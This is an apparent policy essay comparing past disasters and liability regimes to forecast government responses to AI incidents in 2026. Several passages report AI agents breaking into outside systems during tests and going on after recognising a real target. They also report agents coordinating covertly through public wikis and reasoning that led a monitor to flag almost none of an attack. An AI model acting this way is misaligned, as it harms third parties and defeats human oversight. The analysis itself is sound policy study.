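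Feldman had worried that the rigs would leave for other countries, and some did. The first to go was the Ocean Endeavor. Oil & Gas Journal's *Ocean Endeavor to leave Gulf of Mexico for work off Egypt* (2010) reported its move on 9 July. But 41 of the 46 deepwater rigs were still in the Gulf on 10 September. Reuters' *Deepwater rigs moved out of the Gulf of Mexico* (2011) listed eight that had left or were due to leave, for places as far apart as Brazil and Vietnam, and attributed the departures to both the moratorium and the slow permitting that followed it. One of the eight had already come back and another was due to. According to Pelican Institute's *Ten Oil Rigs Have Exited Gulf Since Obama Moratorium Went Into Effect*, the office of Senator David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, counted ten departures, which is still only about a fifth of the rigs.

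When rigs left the Gulf, the risk of a blowout moved with them, and a blowout off Egypt could not pollute the coast of Louisiana. If all 46 rigs had left, the economic cost would have been much higher, but the moratorium would still have protected the Gulf.

### What a ban on a model would leave behind

An AI agent running in a foreign data centre can attack an American hospital about as easily as one running in Virginia. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Australian government systems remotely. A government that shut down its own developers would therefore still face the AI that developers elsewhere kept building.

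A government has real power over a model that a company runs on its own servers. The export-control letter of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline within hours. A government can also set terms for foreign firms that want its customers, as the European Commission does for American firms and the FAA did when it required reinforced cockpit doors on foreign airliners flying to the United States. But such terms don't constrain criminals or hostile armies, which don't need permission to enter its market.

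Open-weight models are the hardest case, because their developers publish the trained parameters and nobody can recall the copies. The best ones are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months. Hugging Face used one to investigate the July attack, but an attacker could also use one after being turned away by an American company.

Those few months limit how long an American halt could last. A halt as long as Salazar's 137 days would use up a good part of the lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. They might slow down too, because some of them train their models on the answers of American ones. A six-year halt, as long as the NRC kept Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor closed, would almost certainly leave foreign firms ahead.

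Salazar could also stop the riskiest wells and leave thousands of others running, but AI's uses don't divide so cleanly. A model that is good at finding security flaws in software helps both attackers and the people who fix the flaws, and the June dispute over Fable 5 was partly about this. Banning the skill would ban much of ordinary programming.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that their critics often object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect, and is largely in private hands. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right, but it is a reason to study the precedents rather than to forecast from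 them.

AI's many uses are a smaller problem for regulators than they may seem when models stay on their developers' servers. A regulator could require licenses for versions with fewer safety filters, such as Mythos 5, and leave those like Fable 5 on general sale, much as Salazar left the producing wells alone. The filters don't always hold, as the jailbreak that prompted the June order showed. The approach fails completely for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can train the filters out.

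### Chips as a point of control

People who think governments can still control AI point to the hardware. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chips as they track uranium, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories, and building in features that report where a chip is. Hatz describes a related proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which a group of states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and deny chips to countries that stay out.

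AI's dependence on data centres and chips is a serious answer to the claim that no government can control it. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a laptop, and a government can cut off the centre's power. The United States can also use chips to exert control abroad, as it tried to in November 2026 when it moved to require licences for data-centre operators in five countries.

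But chip controls affect future models much more than existing ones, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and copying it takes almost none. The uranium comparison is also weakest on quantity. Physics sets how much fissile material a bomb needs, so a limit that worked in 1960 still works. The computing needed to reach a given level of AI skill keeps falling as methods improve, so a rule that covers today's frontier models will miss an equally capable model trained with less computing a year or two later. China is also building its own chips, and export controls give it more reason to.

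| What a government wants to stop | Can it do so alone? | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| A deepwater well off its coast | Yes | Drilling elsewhere, mostly too far away to harm it |
| A model on a domestic company's servers | Yes, within hours | Foreign models that people can use against it |
| Training of a stronger model at home | Yes, while training needs large data centres | Foreign training, slower where chips are scarce |
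| A published open-weight model | No | Every existing copy |

AI's spread across borders therefore seems to undermine one forecast drawn from the precedents, that a national halt would end the danger as it did in the Gulf. A national halt would at best delay the danger, perhaps by a year if chip controls held well. AI's spread doesn't undermine the forecast that Congress would pass stricter rules for American firms, because legislators can respond to public anger whether or not the rules remove the danger. But foreign competition would give the firms a better argument against such rules than the utilities had in 1979, because customers can switch to a Chinese model in an afternoon.

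### When other governments joined in

A government that needs more than time needs help from other governments, and the three precedents differ widely in how much other countries were involved. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, because the harm stayed in Pennsylvania and the United States could fix its own rules. The State Department sent the NRC's reports to other countries, including Ireland and Venezuela, which were considering nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, reassessed its voluntary safety codes and in 1982 began sending expert teams to review plants at the host country's request.

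By contrast, the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet Union said nothing until workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected the radiation two days later and Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One obliges a state to warn others of an accident whose radiation might cross a border, and the other sets out how states request and provide help. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* records that the first was in force by 27 October 1986 and now has 136 parties.

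According to The Option Space, this would probably have taken years without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a Western conference during the Cold War. The agency had both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. A veto could have blocked action in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union did not belong to the OECD, the rich countries' economic club.

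The two conventions also required very little. They obliged governments to warn and help one another, but did not require anyone to build a safer reactor. The treaty on the safety of nuclear plants came only in 1994.

Like the Chernobyl accident, the AI break-ins of 2026 crossed borders, though in Australia they led to little more than an apology, which is about what one would expect when nobody was hurt. But AI lacks a body like the IAEA that rival governments already belong to. States can negotiate a treaty without such a body if they are willing to leave out the great powers. Supporters of a ban on landmines did so in 14 months in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A quick AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the frontier developers.

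The fastest international response followed the 9/11 attacks. On 28 September 2001, 17 days later, the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1373 in a three-minute meeting. United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) includes the full text. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the decision was binding on every member. All states had to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze the money of people involved in terrorism, and deny them shelter. A new committee would monitor progress, and each state had 90 days to report to it.

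Much of the resolution's content already existed. There were twelve counter-terrorism treaties, but few countries had joined them (United Nations, 2001), and only four had ratified a 1999 convention against terrorist financing. The Council reused parts of that convention, which covered only money meant for attacks, and extended the rules to everything a suspect owned. The resolution did not define terrorism, so governments could use the new laws against their opponents.

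The resolution passed so easily because each of the five permanent members could see terrorists as its own enemy, and none had to give up anything it valued. If a terrorist group used an AI model to make a pathogen, the Council could probably act almost as fast. It has a template in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. A resolution that made states punish the misuse of AI would be easy to agree on. One that banned publishing models capable of such help would be much harder, because Chinese firms publish the best open models. If a developer lost control of its own model, the Council would have to restrain American or Chinese firms, and both governments have a veto.

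### China's draft controls and Britain's proposed compact

Only a few governments matter most for AI, which is one advantage it has over many global problems. Washington and Beijing between them have legal power over almost every frontier developer, and both have begun to use it. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

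The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but it would not cover letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. In June the Commerce Department did almost the opposite with Anthropic, treating foreigners' use of a model as an export. A company that served customers in both countries could have to follow rules based on incompatible ideas of where a model is.

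The limits of control are clearer in China's treatment of open models. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, presumably because nobody could get it back. Future open-source exports would need a licence under a simplified procedure, so Beijing could slow the release of open-weight models that make any American halt less effective. It has little reason to do that just to help Washington, and the draft looks more like protection for Chinese technology than an offer to cooperate. But Beijing would have the legal means to act if an incident frightened both governments at once.

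Britain is seeking an international agreement on AI without waiting for a disaster. In a speech on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

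The G20 is a sensible place to start because both the United States and China are members. But it has no permanent staff, its declarations are not binding, and less than two weeks before Burnham's speech, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed robust regulation. The promise to warn other countries about incidents looks the most achievable. It resembles the 1986 notification convention, which the Soviet Union accepted even though Chernobyl had just embarrassed it, and it would not require any country to slow down its developers. Such a duty would have given Australia the right to hear promptly about one of the 2026 break-ins, which its public learned of three months late.

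## Does it matter that the harm may be hard to trace?

A duty to warn other countries about an AI incident helps only if somebody knows that one has happened and whose model was involved. Both were easy to establish in the three disasters. There was little doubt about which utility ran the reactor at Three Mile Island. The FBI published the names of the 19 hijackers three days after the 9/11 attacks. The Coast Guard named BP as a responsible party for the oil spill eight days after the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

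An AI incident may be hard to trace to a model. If an attack took down a hospital's computers, for example, nobody might be able to tell whether a model had helped the attacker. A sceptic about the precedents can argue that public anger and lawsuits both need someone to blame, so an untraceable incident would lead to neither new rules nor compensation.

That argument conflates technology attribution (establishing that AI was involved in a harm) with party attribution (establishing which firm or person is accountable for it).

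Legislators can usually act once they know what kind of technology or activity caused the harm, even if they don't know who was responsible, because their rules apply to the technology or activity as a whole. To create the TSA, Congress needed to know that hijackers had carried knives through airport checkpoints, but not who had sent them. Invading Afghanistan did require knowing who was responsible. A plaintiff in court also has to show that a particular defendant probably caused a particular injury.

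Politicians still find a culprit useful. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill two days after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face, and a week after Hugging Face had blamed an unidentified AI. But COVID-19 suggests that establishing which technology caused the harm matters more. People dispute whether laboratory work was involved at all, and the rules on such work took years to change.

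### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

Hugging Face concluded by itself that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack through a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Its staff had used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it didn't know which model had powered the attack, or whether somebody had jailbroken a commercial model or used an open-weight one.

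Identifying the responsible party took evidence from both companies. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour in its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

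| Case | Intrusion | Detection | Victim told | Made public | Who made the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July (production systems) | Hugging Face, week of 13 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Both companies, by comparing evidence |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two victims it could reach | 30 July | Anthropic, from its own logs |
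| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic, from its own logs |
| OpenAI model in a test by Irregular | By 29 July | By 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | Irregular, the testing firm |
| British test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, before 4 August | 4 August | AISI's security team |

Infosecurity Magazine supplies the September date for Anthropic's fourth case, and OpenAI the dates for its model in Irregular's test.

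Anthropic found its first three cases only by rereading old runs, the earliest of them from April. Neither of the two victims it could reach at first had noticed anything. Anthropic missed the fourth case because the AI agent it used to search the records overlooked a batch of runs. Staff came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR. By then, seven months had passed since the model gained administrator access to a stranger's system and read one person's private information, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

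So these break-ins were traceable mainly because the people running the models kept detailed records, chose to search them, and published what they found. This doesn't show that AI incidents can be traced in general. Even a firm with good records can misread them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff let the test continue.

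A model's written reasoning may also mislead AI monitors. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the records of the Mythos 5 attack, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the system flagged about half. The British case came to light when AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

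Firms can also keep quiet about incidents. In August, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki to exchange messages, and took their findings to Reuters, which published them on 4 September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks*, 2026). Nolan reports that OpenAI had stayed silent for weeks (*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). Reuters then reported, drawing on six independent investigations, that the agents had used more than ten other websites (*Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, 2026).

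Outsiders could do this work because the agents wrote on public pages. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes thousands of messages over several weeks. Victims sometimes publish too. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the research institute Epoch AI describes three events in October in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff. The events involved an outside testing firm, Trajectory Labs.

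Knowing whose model was involved doesn't settle who is responsible. Irregular ran the tests behind all four of Anthropic's cases and the separate OpenAI one, and a Meta model also compromised an outside system in its tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the test machines online, and Opus 4.7 carried on after identifying its target as real. Anthropic approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but a court would have to divide the responsibility. Irregular wouldn't say whether its other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

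### Open models, slow harm and shared causes

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented or stolen machines leaves no log with any developer. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, describes four groups that attacked targets, including health care organisations in Argentina, between May and August. CrowdStrike could tell which models the groups used because all four had left their AI infrastructure open on web servers, a mistake that more careful criminals would have avoided.

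This is partly an old problem. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, but the United States didn't publicly blame the Russian military until the following February. Skilled intelligence agencies can often identify the attacker eventually. AI could make this harder by letting small groups work at the pace of large ones and by removing some of the human habits that give attackers away. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is already making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

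Identifying the model might not help much either. Even if investigators proved that an attacker had used a particular open-weight model, its developer might have published it a year earlier and never dealt with the attacker. Legislators could respond to this technology attribution, but the victims would be no closer to finding a defendant who could pay.

Slow harm is the hardest kind for politics to respond to, because people may be unable to attribute it to the technology. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice made a few more people in every ten thousand delay seeing a doctor. No patient could tell that the advice was the reason. Researchers would have to compare large groups of users and non-users, who differ in many other ways. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a two-year study would describe a product that no longer existed. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United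 States in 1923 and was not fully banned for road vehicles until 1996. Industry resistance explains much of that delay, but it would have been harder to sustain if the harm had been visible in individual children.

When AI is one cause among several, technology attribution may be easy but leave fault largely unresolved. After the strike on the Iranian school, the chief executive of Anthropic did not know what part, if any, its model had played. A firm in this position can point to the humans who approved the target, and those humans can point to the intelligence they had. Deepwater Horizon also had several causes, and Judge Carl Barbier did not divide the fault until September 2014, when he assigned 67 per cent to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. The Interior Department had rewritten its drilling rules long before then, because regulators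 needed to know how wells fail but not each company's share of the fault.

### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax attacks are the best test of whether a political response requires a known culprit. A week after 9/11, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations, and in October to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The photo editor Robert Stevens was the first to die, on 5 October, one day after officials announced that he had anthrax.

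The technology was therefore clear at once, but officials took almost seven years to name a responsible party. The FBI first focused on the wrong man, a former Army researcher named Steven Hatfill. The attorney general publicly called him a "person of interest" in 2002, and in 2008 the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. That August the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins as the attacker. Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had killed himself a week earlier. Investigators had matched the spores genetically to a flask in his care, but in 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from.

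Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens while nobody in government knew who had sent the letters. The Patriot Act of October 2001 barred certain people, including those with serious criminal records, from possessing the most dangerous pathogens. In June 2002, about eight months after Stevens's death, President Bush signed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act. Laboratories had previously had to register only if they sent or received such pathogens. The new Act required every laboratory that possessed them to register, and the Justice Department had to screen everyone with access.

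The anthrax letters are strong evidence that an unknown culprit need not prevent new rules. But the country was already preparing for terrorism when they arrived, and two of them went to senators, so Congress might have acted more slowly otherwise. The slower response to COVID-19 is still consistent with this evidence, since doctors could identify anthrax in a laboratory, while scientists never agreed on the origin of the virus.

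Acting before the culprit was known had a drawback. If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, the attacker was a vetted government scientist who was authorized to handle anthrax, and registration would not have stopped him. The government ordered tighter checks on people who already worked with the most dangerous pathogens only after it had named Ivins. President Barack Obama signed that order in July 2010, and regulators finished the resulting rules, including assessments of whether staff were fit to have access, in 2012. After an AI attack by an unknown party, Congress could make a similar mistake by tightening the rules on American firms' public chatbots when the attacker had used a downloaded model or worked inside a laboratory.

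The courts did much worse. Nobody ever stood trial for the murders. Stevens's widow sued the federal government over the security of its laboratories and settled for $2.5 million in 2011, ten years after her husband's death.

### Deciding in advance who pays

Legislators can spare victims some of this by deciding who will pay before anything goes wrong. Congress did so for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, because electric companies and their suppliers would not build reactors while one accident could bankrupt them. The Act requires the operator to carry insurance that covers anyone who might be liable, including the firms that designed and built the plant. A claimant therefore doesn't need to work out whether a valve maker or a control room crew was to blame. If the regulator formally declares an accident extraordinary, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences,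 so claimants don't have to prove negligence.

In exchange, the Act limits the total that victims can recover. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, reactor operators across the country must pay up to about $158 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider what else to do.

The Price-Anderson scheme worked quickly after Three Mile Island. Within days the insurers had opened an office nearby and begun paying the living expenses of families who had left. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But the NRC decided that the accident did not qualify as extraordinary. About 2,000 people also sued over illnesses they blamed on the radiation, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled against them because they lacked evidence of doses large enough to cause harm. Price-Anderson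 had settled whose insurer would pay, but each plaintiff still had to show that the reactor had made them ill.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 uses a similar device. The company that holds the lease or permit for an offshore well is the "responsible party" and must pay first for the clean-up and other people's losses, whether or not it was careless. Disputes with other firms over fault can be settled later. In 2010 the Act capped payments for those losses at $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP promised to ignore the cap, and on 16 June 2010, under pressure from Obama, it agreed to set aside $20 billion. A claims office run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg had paid out more than $6 billion by early 2012, over two years before Barbier divided the fault among the three firms.

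Courts have occasionally gone further and held firms liable without knowing which of them caused the harm. Some daughters of women who had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, later developed cancer but couldn't prove which of about 200 manufacturers had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them collect from the main manufacturers according to each firm's share of the market. Courts in many other states rejected this approach. The rule also depended on the pills being essentially identical, whereas AI models differ in how safely they behave, so a careful firm could fairly object to paying for a careless one.

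### Nuclear liability for AI

Cristian Trout applies the nuclear model to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Under this proposal, the developer of a frontier model would be liable for any "critical AI occurrence", meaning an event that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so nobody else would be liable. It would also be capped, and developers would have to insure against it.

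Trout would make insurance compulsory for two main reasons. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a bill larger than that doesn't make it more careful. Competition makes this worse, because the firm most likely to press ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger, a form of the winner's curse. An insurer with its own money at stake would have reason to study the risk, inspect the firm and press for stricter regulation. Nuclear insurers did some of this through INPO.

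The argument about a company's assets is weaker now for the largest developers than it was in 2024. A firm as valuable as Anthropic could probably survive a bill the size of BP's, but it could not pay for a pandemic. In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the government should cover the losses that no insurer could and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk.

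The most serious objection is to exclusive liability. A reactor has one operator, who controls nearly everything that happens there. An AI model has a developer, companies that build products on it, and users, and any of them can make it more dangerous. If only the developer pays, a hospital that ignores the developer's warnings has less reason to be careful. Trout's approach looks sensible for incidents inside a laboratory, where the developer is the operator and where most of the 2026 break-ins happened, but much worse for ordinary products.

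Four leading firms would also make a small insurance pool. Each would have to contribute almost $4 billion to raise the roughly $15 billion that reactor owners would together contribute after an accident. The AI firms could afford it, but they would be insuring rivals whose safety practices they cannot inspect.

Critics of Price-Anderson have long called its limit on liability a subsidy, since the public bears any losses above it. The objection is stronger for AI, because Congress was trying in 1957 to start an industry that private firms were afraid to enter, while firms are not holding back from AI for lack of a cap. The best defence of a limit is that insurers will not sell unlimited cover.

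Even a perfectly designed version would remove the need to establish fault, but somebody would still have to identify the model that caused the harm. Identifying the source is trivial for a reactor and feasible for a model on its developer's servers, but it may be impossible for an open-weight model. A law could make developers liable for every copy they had published, but that would probably end open-weight releases by American firms while leaving Chinese firms beyond the reach of American courts.

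### Pricing an AI disaster like a terrorist attack

Another problem for insurers is that they normally set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has hardly any. Carpenter proposes pricing severe AI events the way insurers price terrorism.

The 9/11 attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion but gave them almost no information about how often such attacks would happen. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, stopped covering terrorism, and many ordinary policies soon excluded it. To cover it again, insurers had to learn another way to estimate the risk, so specialists began building scenarios, such as a truck bomb of a given size outside a particular tower. Engineers estimate the damage from each, and security experts judge the relative likelihood of the scenarios. Insurers also limit how many people and buildings they cover near a likely target, which protects them even when the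 estimated probabilities are wrong.

An insurer could do much the same for AI by estimating what would happen if one model's fault stopped several hundred hospitals from working, and then limiting how many clients using that model it covers. The method suits AI because it does not require a history of disasters, but it does not make the probabilities any more reliable, and AI experts disagree enormously about them. A truck bomb damages a few streets, whereas customers of the same model may be in every country, so an insurer could not limit its exposure by distance and would first have to find out which models its clients use.

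In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required private insurers to offer terrorism cover again and committed the government to paying most of the losses above a threshold. At first the government would pay only if the attackers had acted for a foreign person or interest, so a payment could depend on establishing whom they had acted for. Congress dropped that condition in 2007.

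Insurers and their customers have since fought over the same question in cyberattacks. NotPetya cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war and the attacker was Russia. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, six years after the attack. An AI policy that excluded war, or covered only a named model, would invite the same dispute and leave the victim waiting for its money. A policy that paid whenever an AI agent had entered the victim's systems without permission would need only technology attribution, which Hugging Face managed within days.

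## Which precedent fits best?

Insurers can price a disaster that has never happened by inventing scenarios. People forecasting how a government would respond to an AI disaster can draw on history, but it is the history of other technologies, and they have to choose which parts to use.

### What a precedent is for

Forecasters use precedents to judge what will probably happen next. Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that drew lessons for AI policy from nuclear history or theory, and found that most researchers made the comparison for a different purpose. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then followed up the reference lists of the works found. The review left out works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations.

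The works deal with four problems:

- How a powerful technology develops in its early years. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI laboratory could not keep its main ideas secret for long. If it put off safety research until it was about to build something powerful, rivals would be close behind and it would have little time.
- How rival states might avoid disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction belongs here.
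- What international body could oversee AI. Writers usually start from the IAEA, and most of them doubt that its methods would work on software.
- How to regulate safety at home. These works are mostly recent, and they draw on reactor licensing, accident reporting and nuclear liability law.

Hatz identifies three uses of the nuclear analogy that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be much alike. The analogy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help writers explain how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War. It also supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control, as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and a treaty that froze one country's lead in AI would probably look just as unfair to the others. Finally, the analogy widens the range of options people will discuss, because serious officials once proposed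 handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

Hatz thinks that critics who stress AI's many uses overlook these functions. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to drop the analogy, but it doesn't help a forecaster. The prediction that another Three Mile Island would bring a strong regulator fails if AI lacks whatever produced the old result. The critics have a point here, because reactors and nuclear materials were the NRC's whole job, whereas the hospitals, banks and airlines that use AI already have their own regulators, and each of those regulators might claim part of the response.

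### If AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, that it will take decades to change the economy, and that people can keep it under control. On this view, no single disaster can be the model for AI, because AI is not a single industry.

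For accidents, they think the right comparison is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. A reactor accident mostly harms the country that allowed it, so governments have a reason to regulate and little reason to race. But they would regulate AI sector by sector. Their best example is self-driving cars, where several American regulators share the work and can withdraw a company's licence. Waymo, which has a strong safety record, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They contrast this with social media, where it is very hard to show that an algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

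A forecaster who accepted this would pick a precedent from the field in which the AI was used. If trading software caused a market crash, for instance, the precedent would be the Flash Crash of 2010, after which American regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading without creating a new agency.

The 2026 break-ins are a problem for this approach. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from deploying it, but most of the break-ins happened while developers or their contractors were testing models. No sector regulator covers a laboratory test. The harm also crossed borders, as the Australian government found. In fairness, they set aside cyberattacks on other countries as misuse, and few people in 2025 expected a developer to commit one by accident.

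*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues instead that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. If the reply is right, past technologies are a poor guide to how much damage AI could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they say there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk and that estimates of it often differ by orders of magnitude. But their claim is about the probability of a catastrophe. Government responses to catastrophes do have a reference class, which includes responses to reactor accidents, oil spills and epidemics. The warning signs that AI Impacts collected are a crude example of such a class.

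### A search by stated criteria

Another way to choose a precedent is to fix the criteria first and see which cases meet them. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, did this for American federal agencies. They published it through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, because researchers had until then mostly picked their case studies by intuition. They chose six variables that seemed important for an AI regulator:

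| Variable | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Intensity of regulation | Number of words such as "shall" and "must" in the agency's rules |
| Expertise | Share of staff with a doctorate |
| Enforcement against powerful companies | Fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 share index |
| Use of risk assessment | How often its rules use terms such as "risk-based" |
| Attention to uncertainty | How often its rules use terms such as "scenario analysis" |
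| Attention to rare catastrophes | How often its rules use terms such as "low probability high consequence" |

They had to discard the last variable because two experts, asked whether each search term captured the idea, agreed on only 46 per cent of the terms, which is no better than chance. That is a serious loss, since rare catastrophes are what many people fear most from AI.

For the other five variables, they rescaled the results so that the lowest agency got 0 and the highest got 1, then averaged them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came first, with almost twice the score of the second-place Federal Reserve. Six of the top nine agencies regulate finance. The NRC was ninth. It did very well on risk assessment and uncertainty, but only around the middle on fines for large companies. Neither the TSA nor the offshore safety bureau created after Deepwater Horizon made the list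 of high scorers, although the offshore drilling rules are among the most restrictive in the federal code. The Coast Guard, which took over the steamboat inspectors' work in the 1940s, did make the list.

The method has weaknesses. A count of "must" rises with the length of the rules as well as their strictness. Anderson-Samways and colleagues checked their results with only five interviews, and they offer the list as cases to study, not as a ranking. The list dates from April 2024, before the 2026 incidents and the bills that followed. Wei and Heim's comparison of nine industries is newer, but it covers only incident reporting.

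Another problem is that the search identifies agencies whose rules an AI regulator could learn from, while a forecaster needs to know how those agencies came to exist, which it doesn't explain. President Richard Nixon created the EPA in 1970 by combining existing offices, after years of growing concern about pollution. The 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara was one of several influences.

### The Morris worm

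Computing has its own precedent. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. According to the University of St Andrews' *The first Internet worm (1988)*, Morris meant no harm and was experimenting with what was possible.

According to GAO (1989), the audit office of Congress, the worm got in by exploiting a debugging feature in a mail program and a flaw in a program that looked up users. It also guessed passwords and used a feature that let people move between trusted machines without typing one. The first reports came at 9 p.m., and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of computers.

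The worm destroyed no files, but it made so many copies of itself that machines slowed down or stopped. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is a guess. Someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the institute's computers, and others applied that rate to the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected, with losses of $100,000 to $10 million. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks.

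No agency was responsible for the internet as a whole, so people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Some disconnected their computers, which protected the machines but made it harder to learn about the fix. University experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days, and government staff played only a small part.

The official response was quick and mild. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that on 14 November, 12 days after the worm appeared, an official of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the head of a Carnegie Mellon University institute agreed to set up what became the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). It began with a five-person centre and more than 100 specialists on call, and it could recommend fixes but not impose them. DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise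 in house, so the centre would coordinate outside experts. GAO also wanted a stronger body, a group of federal agencies that would set security policy for the whole internet.

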